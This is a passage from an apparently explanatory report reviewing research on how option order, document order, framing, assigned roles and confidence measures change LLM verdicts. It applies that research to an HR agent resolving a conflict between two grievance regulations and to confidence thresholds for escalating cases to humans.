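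A model that flipped on all five cases with a mild skew of 0.144 would have the same bias score, but an operator couldn't rely on any of its verdicts. The flip rate measures how many employees are affected, and the skew shows which way a fixed option order will push their verdicts. This invented model leans towards A, so with "escalate" listed last it would send few of its doubtful cases to a human. Moving "escalate" to the top would raise the escalation rate without making the model better at recognising doubt.

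In the fourth case, the employee reaches a human only if "escalate" is option A. Small models do behave like this. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked a heavily compressed model with 0.6 billion parameters what would be most useful at home in a power failure. The model answered A in all four orders of the options, whether A was the flashlights or the insect spray.

Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. More accurate models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Flips were also more common on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, consistent with Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's earlier conjecture that order matters most when a model is unsure. The skew instead correlated with how strongly each model favoured particular letters, which the researchers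 estimated on separate questions.

This is fairly good news for a confidence trigger based on answer probability. If verdicts flip mostly when the top two options have similar probabilities, many unstable cases will also have low confidence, and the trigger will catch them.

### Why a near-perfect score says little

The best models now show almost no order effect on standard exams. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the US law school admission test, whose logic and reading questions have five options each. Ku shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from past tests. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before the shuffle and 98.7% after, and Claude Opus 4 went from 97.9% to 98.0%.

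Changes on individual questions can cancel out in overall accuracy, so it is more informative to count the questions that changed. Among the six large models, shuffling turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions. For two small models it did so on 25% and 30%, although their overall scores moved by less than a point. These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so they understate how often answers changed. They also include changes that would have happened on a rerun without shuffling. When Ku ran the identical prompt five times, the small models gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of questions, so much of the apparent effect of shuffling in those models is probably noise.

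Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four commercial models on questions from five exam subjects, trying every order of the options over 24,000 calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's baseline accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Frontier models score above that band on the standard exam, so the test could hardly have found a bias in them. Tamba argues that the absence of a signal there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

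Ok and colleagues derive a bound that helps explain the upper limit of Tamba's band. A question that flips gets at least one wrong answer over a full set of K rotations, so the flip rate can be at most K times the error rate. With four options and 99% accuracy, no more than 4% of questions can flip. In Ok and colleagues' data, flips became more common as accuracy fell, so a model below the band's lower limit of 60% isn't necessarily free of the bias. The bias may just be hard to distinguish from the model's other errors.

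An agent is unlikely to score near the ceiling on contested rule conflicts. Suppose that in 75% of such cases, it picks the same verdict as HR would from a list of three. The same bound then allows flips in up to 75% of cases. This is only an upper limit, but it means we can't assume that a clean result on the law school test would hold for the grievance case.

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) tested five models by swapping the order of two possible answers. When a supporting passage made the right answer clear, four of the five scored above 90% in either order. Order made a large difference when the choice was a matter of judgment. When asked to pick the more persuasive of two replies from an online debate, all five models did better when that reply came second. Gemma-3-12B scored 82% in that order and 30% in the other. But when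 asked to choose the better of two long answers to a question, four of the five did better when the good answer came first. The direction of the bias can therefore reverse between tasks, so an operator can't measure it on one kind of question and correct for it on another.

These models are old, and the judges' exam suggests that the problem isn't inevitable. With the question hidden, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 picked the right answer only about half the time, so its accuracy had plenty of room to vary with the position of the correct answer, but it varied by just 8.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy went from 12% when the correct answer came first to 65% when it came last. GPT-5.6 reasons before it answers, and Sonnet 4.6 didn't in that test. A capable model can apparently be unsure without choosing by position, but a particular model has to be tested on doubtful cases to find out whether it does.

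### Which regulation comes first?

A model can also give different weight to the same two texts depending on which comes first. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested this with 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Reversing the pages changed an average of 18.6% of answers across six open models, ranging from 11.4% to 25.2% by model. The researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, so random word choice didn't affect the results. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with it second.

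The average answer probability differed by only about one percentage point between the two orders. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with a confidence of 1.000 in one order and "no" with a confidence of 1.000 in the other, so no confidence threshold would have caught the flip. The pattern seen in multiple-choice exams, where answers flip when probabilities are close, therefore can't be relied on when the documents themselves conflict.

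Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six models, was only 2.1 points more accurate with the correct page first, a difference that could be chance. It still changed 11.4% of its answers when the order changed. Comparing only the two accuracy figures would have missed most of those changes.

Other experiments disagree about which position has the advantage. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes early text as an anchor when documents conflict. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), the first of four ambiguous pieces of evidence had more than half of the measured influence on the answer, even after shuffling, though evidence can influence an answer without changing the verdict. But *The SMeL Test* (2025), which set Encyclopaedia Britannica against Reddit, found that Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate when the encyclopaedia came first, while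 GPT-4o was more accurate when it came second. The order had no detectable effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, used documents closer to workplace rules. An "official guideline" recommended one option and a "team update" recommended another, for example Agile and Waterfall as ways to run a project. For each of 13 pairs of words, Fitch swapped both the order of the documents and which source recommended which word, so that any bias toward a particular word cancelled out. In the cleanest comparison, moving a document from second to first place multiplied the odds of its answer by about 1.7. Presenting it as the update instead of the guideline multiplied them by about 8, although a university would often want the model to follow the official text.

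Regulations 10.206 and 10.213 have the same rank, so a source label can't help the model choose between them, and their order may matter more. In Fitch's experiment, the order effect was strongest when the two documents had neutral headings and identical sentence structure. Being listed first then multiplied a document's odds of being chosen by almost 6. Two regulations from the same university look more like that pair than like a guideline and a team update. But Fitch tested only one small model, Google's Gemma 4-e4b, on documents about a sentence long.

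Order could matter more or less in a rule conflict than it did in the health experiment. The models already knew a good deal about health, and answered 82% of the questions correctly without any documents. They would know much less about one university's grievance rules, so they would have less knowledge to counter the influence of the first text. But regulations, unlike most web pages, have dates, ranks and cross-references that a careful reader can use to settle a conflict. The six models were also small, with reasoning turned off where it was on by default. The largest model Weng and colleagues tested showed no excess flips when they moved a safety policy's exceptions, so a strong model may well cope with two regulations in either order.

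Order can also carry information, because a model given two undated regulations might reasonably treat the second as newer and apply that one. If the prompt gives the dates, the order should make no difference.

In practice, the order of the rules often depends on how the employee phrases the question, because retrieval systems usually put the passage most similar to the question first. If an employee asks about "grieving my termination", the agent will probably read Regulation 10.206 before 10.213, while a question about "a regulation HR misapplied" will probably reverse that order.

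## Does it matter how the case is told and what role the model is given?

An employee who asks HR about a dismissal usually gives an account of what happened, and their manager would give a different one. The operator also shapes the exchange by giving the agent a role, such as "You are a helpful HR assistant", and by choosing where the instructions go and what form the answer takes. None of this changes the regulations, but the account may be the only evidence the agent has. That makes it harder to decide which changes in the telling should leave the verdict unchanged than it was for paraphrases or the order of options.

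### One dispute in twelve versions

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much a model's moral judgment depends on how the story is told. It uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged each post. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

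A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Three contained surface edits, such as an extra sentence about the weather. Six contained a persuasion cue, such as a claim that all the narrator's friends agreed with them. The last two changed the point of view. One retold the quarrel in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed every trace of Reddit. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. The four models made 129,156 judgments on altered posts and 35,268 on the originals.

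On a smaller sample, the researchers kept the story the same and changed the request. In one variant, they moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. In another, they asked for the explanation before the verdict. In a third, they sent the story without instructions or a list of verdicts.

| Change | Flip rate, all four models | Lowest model | Highest model |
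|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise floor) | 8.3% | 3.9% (GPT-4.1) | 13.4% (DeepSeek V3) |
| Surface edit | 7.5% | 7.1% (Claude 3.7) | 8.2% (DeepSeek V3) |
| Persuasion cue | 10.8% | 10.0% (Qwen2.5) | 12.1% (GPT-4.1) |
| Point of view | 24.3% | 17.2% (GPT-4.1) | 30.2% (Qwen2.5) |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 22.5% | 11% (Claude 3.7) | 39% (GPT-4.1) |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | 13% (Claude 3.7) | 30% (Qwen2.5) |
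| No forced choice | 55.0% | 47% (GPT-4.1) | 69% (Qwen2.5) |

Surface edits may have had a small effect, although they seem to change verdicts no more often than noise does. The noise floor is a little too high for a fair comparison because it is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree, and three runs have more chances to disagree than one rerun does. That is why DeepSeek V3 looks steadier after an edit than with no edit. A single rerun would probably have changed between 3% and 6% of verdicts.

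The point-of-view result is well above any version of the floor, but its name is somewhat misleading. The first-person version flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and the third-person version flipped 27.3%. Both versions also replaced the forum's question and its answer labels, for example with "Am I at fault?", which isn't quite the same question. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault without necessarily being an asshole. The change of narrator may account for only the six-point difference between the two versions.

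The flip rates of about 23% for changes to the request come from 100 unaltered posts, which the researchers chose so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. The small sample therefore exaggerates the gap between these flip rates and the noise floor. Even so, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions moved to the system prompt, although it was the most consistent of the four models when the researchers reran an identical prompt. Testing it only by rerunning prompts would therefore have made it seem very reliable.

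The 55% figure for no forced choice is the least certain. Without a list of verdicts, the models wrote ordinary advice, and another model classified each reply as one of the five verdicts. Two people also labelled 59 of the replies, a sample weighted towards ambiguous ones. The classifier agreed with one person on 48% of them and with the other on 56%, while the two people agreed with each other on 68%. Some of the apparent flips must therefore be classification errors. The people and the classifier agreed much more often on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the 55% figure. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%.

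An HR agent that chats with employees works a lot like this last variant. It writes a sympathetic reply, and then a program extracts "grievance allowed" or "not allowed" from it. The extraction can go wrong even when the reply is fine, and the agent may be less likely to say no in a friendly reply than on a form with boxes to tick.

### Self-defence can backfire

The persuasion cues often did not make models side with the narrator. The share of verdicts against narrators rose by 4.3 percentage points when they claimed that other people blamed them, and by 1.9 points when they insisted that they had done nothing wrong.

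In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine makes her anxious. In the original, he ends by asking whether he was wrong, and three of the four models blamed no one. The altered version replaces the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic". The models moved away from the view the user expressed, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

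It may not be a mistake, though. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the editing model to delete anything that contradicted the new sentence, including admissions such as "I probably overreacted". A narrator who no longer shows any regret looks worse, and that is relevant on a forum about bad behaviour.

Newer models show a similar pattern in criminal cases. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented cases, with and without a statement from the defendant that justified the act, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy. Depending on the model, the statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions. It made verdicts harsher on average in 15 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher in 13.7% of decisions and more lenient in 7.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash became harsher in 5.3% and more lenient in 15.0%. Some simulated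 jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Wu does not report how often verdicts change when the same case is simply rerun, so some of the changes are noise, but noise alone would not push most models in the same direction.

In the grievance case, whether an employee without permanent status can grieve a termination doesn't depend on the employee's innocence or remorse. If "I did nothing wrong" changed the model's verdict in either direction, the model would be judging the employee's character instead of whether the employee can file a grievance.

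### Which verdicts flip most easily

"No one at fault" was the verdict that flipped most often in the Reddit experiment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report flip rates of 54.0% for that verdict, 50.6% for blaming everyone, 29.8% for blaming the narrator and 8.9% for blaming the other party. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, because the paper elsewhere gives 30.2% for "no one at fault", and the four rates together imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the reported rate across all altered posts is 12.4%.

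Most of the flips mattered to the person asking. In 58% of them, the narrator went from blamed to not blamed or the reverse.

In a rule conflict, the closest equivalent to "no one at fault" is probably the verdict that the rules do not settle the case. If that verdict changes as easily, a small difference in how the case is told could lead the model to give a confident yes or no when the case should go to a human. This is only an analogy, because the Reddit posts contain no written rules, but both verdicts lie between two firmer ones.

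Repeated runs gave some warning of which verdicts would flip. For 200 posts, the researchers ran the original 15 times and measured how widely the verdicts spread, using normalized entropy:

spread = −(1 / ln 5) × Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of runs that gave verdict k, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. If all 15 runs agree, the spread is 0. A split of 14 to 1 gives 0.15, and a split of 10 to 5 gives 0.40.

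Posts with more spread in their verdicts flipped more often when the researchers altered them. The paper's abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model, but in a stricter analysis in the body they range from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. That analysis measures spread on runs 2 to 15 and counts flips against run 1. If the same run counts towards both, one odd verdict increases the spread and also makes the altered versions look like flips, which inflates the correlation. The lower figures are therefore the better ones to use.

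Spread across repeated runs is a real but fairly weak signal that a verdict will flip when the story is told differently. On the fitted curves, posts with a spread of 0.4 flipped 35% to 55% of the time, but posts with a spread of only 0.05 still flipped 15% to 25% of the time. Many verdicts that looked settled still changed, which limits what a trigger based on spread could catch.

Reasoning before answering didn't help much either. Four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the form of the request changed. The fairest comparisons use the same underlying model with and without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured forms of the request for 69.2% of texts with reasoning and 67.8% without. The figures for DeepSeek were 61.3% and 58.6%. GPT-5 became fairly robust when it reasoned about the insurance claims discussed earlier, perhaps partly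 because an insurance policy gives a model a text to reason from, which everyday quarrels lack. The models in the Reddit experiment also date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better.

### The same facts with a different slant

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *Framing Matters* that changes like those in the Reddit experiment alter the facts as well as the framing. They built a test meant to vary only the framing, and compared the results with those of an ordinary paraphrase. In their main condition, the narration emphasises a different value. For example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".

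On average, this flipped 36% to 47% of the decisions of three small open models, compared with 18% to 22% for the paraphrase. On US Supreme Court cases, where the model had to choose the winning side, it flipped 40% to 49%, compared with 19% to 25% for the paraphrase. More vivid descriptions of the options flipped no more decisions than a paraphrase did. The researchers report similar patterns in larger and closed models.

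These rates measure deliberate slanting, since the narration always favored the option the model had not chosen. The facts may also not have stayed fixed, because an idea can be contested without being harmful. But employees who write to HR have a stake in the answer and will slant their accounts too, often without meaning to. "My manager ignored the evaluation rules" and "My manager handled my evaluation informally" could describe the same meeting.

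The most dramatic framing result comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), in which 82 models voted for option A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while anyone who chooses B survives only if enough others also choose B. In one wording, which starts from the individual, A is safe and B may be fatal. In the other, which starts from the group, everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the first wording and 68.8% under the second. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes refused to choose, but when they did choose, they always picked A under the first wording and B under the second.

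This result comes from one task with one pair of prompts that are not perfectly equivalent. They treat an exact tie differently, and only the first mentions that every living human is voting. The wording also has a sensible reason to matter here, because choosing B is reasonable for someone who expects most others to choose it, and if everyone reads the same prompt, emphasising the group makes others more likely to choose B. The meaning of a regulation doesn't depend on what other readers will do, so an effect this large would be surprising in the grievance case.

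However, some rules can be worded in two equivalent ways that differ in emphasis. "Employees without permanent status cannot grieve a termination" and "Only employees with permanent status can grieve a termination" exclude the same people. An operator could test an agent with both.

### Permissions and suggestions

Policies also differ in how binding they are. A staff handbook may require an action, permit it, or describe what usually happens unless someone decides otherwise. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested a simple version of this difference with seven models and two economic games. In one game, four players each take up to 30 tokens from a shared pool, and each token becomes worth less as the group takes more. In the other, they each contribute up to 30 tokens to a joint project that needs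 60.

The prompt included a default answer, a number filled in in advance, and one of four sentences about it. The researchers measured the default's pull, which is the probability the model gave to that number with the default minus the probability it gave to the same number without it. A pull of 1 would mean that the default completely determined the answer.

| Sentence about the pre-filled number D | Pull, shared pool | Pull, joint project |
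|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value D has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of D is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests D; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The third sentence, which most emphasises the model's freedom to choose, had the weakest effect in both games. The fourth, which is closest to an instruction, had a stronger effect than the neutral first sentence in the shared-pool game but a weaker one in the joint project.

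Some of this is justified by the sentences' meaning, because "the system suggests" recommends a number. But all four sentences leave the choice open, and nothing in the second justifies a much stronger effect than the third. Individual models varied more than the averages. For example, when the number filled in for the shared pool was 26, which no sensible strategy recommends, Qwen3.5-9B gave that number a probability of 0.27 after the first sentence, 0.90 after the second and 0.00 after the third.

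Those numbers are answer probabilities, so a confidence trigger would use them directly. With a threshold of 0.80, a model that settled on 26 after the second sentence would act without asking anyone. An operator who writes "the default answer for probationary staff is no" into an agent's instructions may be raising the agent's confidence in "no" as well as telling it the rule. The experiment used numbers in games and switched off reasoning in the GPT models, so it shows only that such an effect is possible. It also didn't test "must"; its strongest wording was a suggestion.

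### What a role does to the verdict

Many operators begin an agent's instructions by assigning it a role. There is little evidence about the roles an HR agent might have, and it is hard to find a direct comparison of, say, a "compliance officer" and a "helpful assistant" on the same rule conflict. Experiments with other roles give mixed results.

The jurors in Wu's experiment had political profiles ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Compared with neutral jurors, conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts and liberal jurors milder ones. A defendant's statement also worked better on jurors whose politics suited the defendant's background, and for most models this match mattered more than how moving or remorseful the statement was. The profiles stated each juror's politics, so the models were partly doing what the prompt asked. "Compliance officer" is a vaguer instruction,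 and it is unclear which way it should shift a model's answers.

A model that answers consistently in one role can still answer differently in another. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave 15 models a moral questionnaire while they played various characters. Within a single character, some models' answers varied more than ten times as much as others', and the Claude models were the most consistent. But all the models' answers shifted by similar amounts from one character to another.

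Roles seem to have less influence where the model can check the facts. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), models analysed political statements as advocates for an assigned side, and fact-checking overrode the role regardless of where the role appeared in the prompt or how it was worded. A rule conflict is only partly checkable. The model can check what Regulation 10.206 says, but deciding which of the two regulations prevails takes judgment, which a role has more room to influence.

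Giving a model a job title also doesn't guarantee that it will act like people who hold that job. *Judge AI* repeated an experiment on human judges and law students that varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strong the precedent was. In the role of judge, GPT-4o behaved more like the students. It was more formalistic, which means it followed the legal rule more closely than experienced judges do. Similarly, an agent in the role of a compliance officer might apply Regulation 10.206 more strictly than the university's actual officers would, which matters if the correct verdict is the one those officers would give.

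A role can also influence a model before it reaches a verdict. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that models summarising court cases slanted their summaries towards an assigned role, such as defence attorney. Agents often summarise a long exchange before they decide. If an agent "for the HR department" summarises the employee's emails, it may fail to mention the missing evaluation, and then even a neutral decision based on that summary would be wrong.

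Some designers try to write impartiality into the role. *DiscernBench* (2026) includes a "Policy Agent", which judges whether a request would exceed someone's authority. It is told to ignore urgency, authority and social pressure unless the underlying facts change. That rule is sensible, but telling a model to be objective doesn't necessarily work. When Hwang and colleagues tried such an instruction on their three small models, flip rates rose from 22–32% to 51–53%. Random answers to a two-option question would flip about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general without making them more sensitive to framing.

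A fair test of roles has to control for where the role appears. Developers normally put the role in the system prompt, and in the Reddit experiment, moving the instructions there changed 22.5% of verdicts without any new role. A test of the "compliance officer" role should therefore compare it with another role in the same place, not with a prompt that has no system message.

### What a role does to confidence

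A role can also change a model's stated confidence without improving its accuracy. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had three models from 2024 answer science questions in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the models gave higher estimates of how many answers would be right in the expert role and lower estimates in the layman role.

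The design weakens this result somewhat. The model was told "You are" an expert when it answered the questions, but for the estimate it was given a description of a third person, A, and asked how many questions A could answer. It is reasonable to expect more of an expert, but it is a mistake to use that estimate as a measure of the model's own accuracy.

A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by telling the model in both prompts that it is a person of a certain race, gender and age. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet then underestimated their scores by amounts that varied between groups, although their answers hardly changed. GPT-4o's estimates varied less. The paper didn't test job titles, but if they have a similar effect, the same model would clear a confidence threshold more often when told it is a "senior compliance officer" than when told it is a "trainee".

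The evidence is better for a more basic difference in role, whether an answer appears as the model's own or as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four answers, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the model's turn of the conversation in one version and in the user's turn in the other. They tested all four answers to each question, so most of the answers were wrong and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them.

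The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own:

| Measure of confidence | Average increase | Smallest, by model | Largest, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.0 (Qwen3 30B) | 31.2 (Gemma 3 4B) |
| Stated confidence, as a percentage | 18.1 points | 1.5 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 35.4 (Qwen3 30B) |
| Stated confidence, in words such as "high" | 26.8 points | 2.5 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 46.1 (Qwen3 30B) |

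Calibration was also worse on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, so the extra confidence was not justified. Qwen3 30B had the smallest increase on P(True) and the largest on both kinds of stated confidence, so an operator can't rule out the effect in a model by testing only one measure.

The layout of the conversation therefore matters for a trigger even when nobody has chosen a persona. Suppose the HR agent answers "no grievance" and gives its own answer a P(True) of 0.85. If a program pasted the same answer into a user's message and asked the same question, a shift of average size would lower the score to about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.80, the agent would answer the employee under the first layout and call a human under the second.

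### When the teller's viewpoint is evidence

Some of these shifts are clearly errors, because a verdict on a written rule shouldn't depend on where the instructions appear in the prompt. But shifts caused by how the case is told are not always wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a careful change of viewpoint can alter how intentional an act seems, or how close the people are.

A narrator can supply facts that only they know. The Reddit experiment uses "They've done this kind of thing before" as a persuasion cue, but the sentence also reports a pattern of behaviour, and a model shouldn't ignore that testimony. The experiment can't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of its rhetoric.

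For a rule conflict, a narrower test is whether the rules make the detail a condition. A missing probation evaluation passes this test, but "I gave this place everything" does not, even if it is sincere. The test is much harder to apply to a quarrel between friends, where almost anything could affect who is to blame, so flip rates from Reddit probably overstate how much someone who runs an HR agent should worry about how a case is told.

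In the grievance case, the employee's description also helps determine what the complaint is about. The same employee could say either "I want to challenge my dismissal" or "I want to challenge how HR applied the evaluation rule" about the same events, but these are different requests. A model that answers them differently may be reading Regulation 10.213 correctly. It should still check whether the events support the second description, since anyone could learn to use that phrase.

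How far to trust an account also depends on who gives it. A first-person account comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, while a third-person account might be a case file that somebody has already checked. If the employee writes that no evaluation took place and the manager writes that it did, the agent has good reason to be less sure than if both agreed. That doubt is about a fact, and HR can settle it by looking for the evaluation. If both accounts contain the same undisputed facts, the agent should reach the same verdict on what the regulations require, whoever is asking.

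A role can also legitimately change the task. An agent that represents the employee should look for the strongest argument that Regulation 10.213 applies, while one that answers for HR should predict what HR will decide. These agents could give different answers without being unreliable, because the operator has asked them different questions. But it is a problem if an operator adds "You are a supportive assistant" to make the replies friendlier and the verdict changes as well.

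## Does stated confidence show when a verdict depends on wording?

A verdict that depends on how an employee describes a case would be tolerable if the agent's confidence dropped when this happened, because the trigger would then send those cases to a human. Stated confidence is the easiest measure of confidence to use, since many commercial models don't provide their answer probabilities.

A model's stated confidence can change when nothing relevant has, as with the two employees who got "no" at 0.74 and 0.66 for the same question. It can also stay the same when the answer changes. For example, one employee might get "no" at 90% while another with identical facts gets "yes" at 90%, and neither case would reach a human. At least one of those scores is badly wrong, because if "no" is 90% likely to be right, "yes" is at most 10% likely.

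*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) defines measures for both failures. Each measure compares the confidence scores, c, that a method gives to several answers to the same question. The standard deviation, SD, is how far a set of scores typically lies from its average.

robustness = 1 − average of SD(c over prompts that gave the same answer)

stability = 1 − average of SD(c over runs that gave the most common answer)

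sensitivity = average of |D(common, rare) − D(common, common)|

The averages cover all the questions in a test. For robustness, the researchers reword the prompt and keep only the rewordings that produce the same answer as the original. For stability, they keep the prompt unchanged and collect ten answers with the usual randomness. For sensitivity, they group those ten answers by meaning. D(common, rare) is the average difference in confidence between an answer from the largest group and one from the smallest. Subtracting the average difference within the largest group removes ordinary variation.

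Suppose an operator runs the grievance question ten times and gets "no" seven times, always with 90% confidence, and "yes" three times, always with 85% confidence. Stability is a perfect 1 and sensitivity is 0.05. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, the agent would act on whichever verdict came up.

Low sensitivity isn't always a fault. An agent that is torn between two verdicts should report about 50% for each, which makes the difference about zero. Low sensitivity is a problem when two incompatible answers both get high scores. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because the formula ignores which answer got the higher score. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-70B was 100% confident that a lens thicker at its edges is convex and 0% confident that it is concave. Concave is correct, but the sensitivity for that question is still 1, the maximum.

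### A score that ignores the answer

A confidence score can look good on the standard tests even if it doesn't depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues show this with a simulation of 100,000 questions. Each question has a difficulty d, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and ten answers, each correct with probability 1 − d. One simulated method gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, 1 − d.

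This method has a sensitivity of 0, but its calibration error is only 0.01, since 90% of the answers to a question with a difficulty of 0.1 are correct. It also appears to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the usual measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and this method gets 0.83 because most right answers come from easy questions and most wrong ones from hard questions.

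An HR agent could behave the same way. If it reported 95% on every question about holidays and 60% on every question about grievances, it might be well calibrated over a year of cases. But it would report 60% whether it told the dismissed employee "yes" or "no". An operator could use these scores to identify difficult topics, but not to tell whether a particular verdict came from an unlucky wording.

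### Steady scores for changing answers

Xia and colleagues then tested ten real confidence methods on 11 models, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. For robustness, they used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question". GPT-4o judged which answers meant the same thing, and two people checked a sample of its groupings and approved at least 96% of them. The researchers left out agreement over repeated runs because their own measures already need repeated answers.

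The table shows the range across the four question sets for six of the methods, averaged over models.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| P(True) | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Answer probability, adjusted for length | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| The same, after calibration | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 |
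| Classifier reading the model's state after the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Classifier reading the model's state before the answer | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence hardly changed when the prompt or the answer changed. Its sensitivity was 0.084 when the two answers were both right or both wrong, and only slightly higher, at 0.089, when one was right and the other wrong. For P(True), sensitivity rose from 0.231 to 0.347 between the same two cases.

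The last row shows a real counterpart of the simulated method, a classifier that predicts, before the model writes anything, whether the answer will be correct. Its score therefore can't depend on the answer. The classifier still had the best average rank of the ten methods across all measures, partly because any score fixed before the answer is automatically perfectly stable.

The high robustness of stated confidence is weak evidence of its quality, because any method looks steadier and less sensitive when its scores fall in a narrower range. Calibrating the answer probability raised its robustness from about 0.95 to 0.99 and cut its sensitivity to about a quarter, but its AUROC stayed the same because calibration had only narrowed the range of scores. A model that writes "95%" after almost every answer looks steady for the same reason. On one set of questions about obscure people and things,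 the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 61 percentage points, so the scores were steady but far too high.

The robustness measure also omits the cases that matter most to an operator, those where rewording changed the answer. These made up between 12% and 36% of rewordings, depending on the question set. A robustness of 0.99 therefore describes only how confidence behaves when the wording doesn't affect the answer. The sensitivity figures are more relevant to flipped verdicts, although those flips came from random word choice, not rewording.

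Averages can also hide large swings. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers to a trivia question about the element Ti under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 100% five times and 0% the other five. The question wrongly gives 22 as the element's atomic weight (it is the atomic number), so the model may have had some reason for doubt, but that reason was present under all ten instructions.

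### Rewording the confidence question

In those tests, the researchers reworded the request for an answer but not the request for a confidence score. In a separate test, they reworded only the confidence request. Three versions asked for a probability from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100%, or from 0 to 10. Two others asked for "confidence" or "certainty". The last two had the model choose from 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain", either in a plain list or labeled with letters.

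Robustness fell to 0.913, compared with 0.986 for rewording the answer prompt. Robustness is one minus the average standard deviation, so the average standard deviation rose from about 1.4 percentage points to about nine. A standard deviation can be at most half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so the highest and lowest scores for an answer were at least 17 points apart on average, which is easily enough to cross a threshold.

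Some of that spread comes from converting phrases into numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "Almost certain" as 95%, so a model that wrote "100%" in a numerical version could not get the same score in a version that used phrases. Scores also agreed better among the numerical versions than between numerical and phrase versions. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most trouble, especially with the lettered list. The nine points are therefore an estimate of the combined effect of changing wording and format, and substituting a synonym would probably have a smaller effect.

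Confidence ratings also vary when the same question is rerun. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), models rated the same answers repeatedly, and Claude's ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.1 points on a broad exam but 12.7 points on very hard science questions. Xia and colleagues turned off random word choice for their robustness tests, so rerun noise probably doesn't explain their nine points. An operator who leaves random word choice on would get both kinds of variation.

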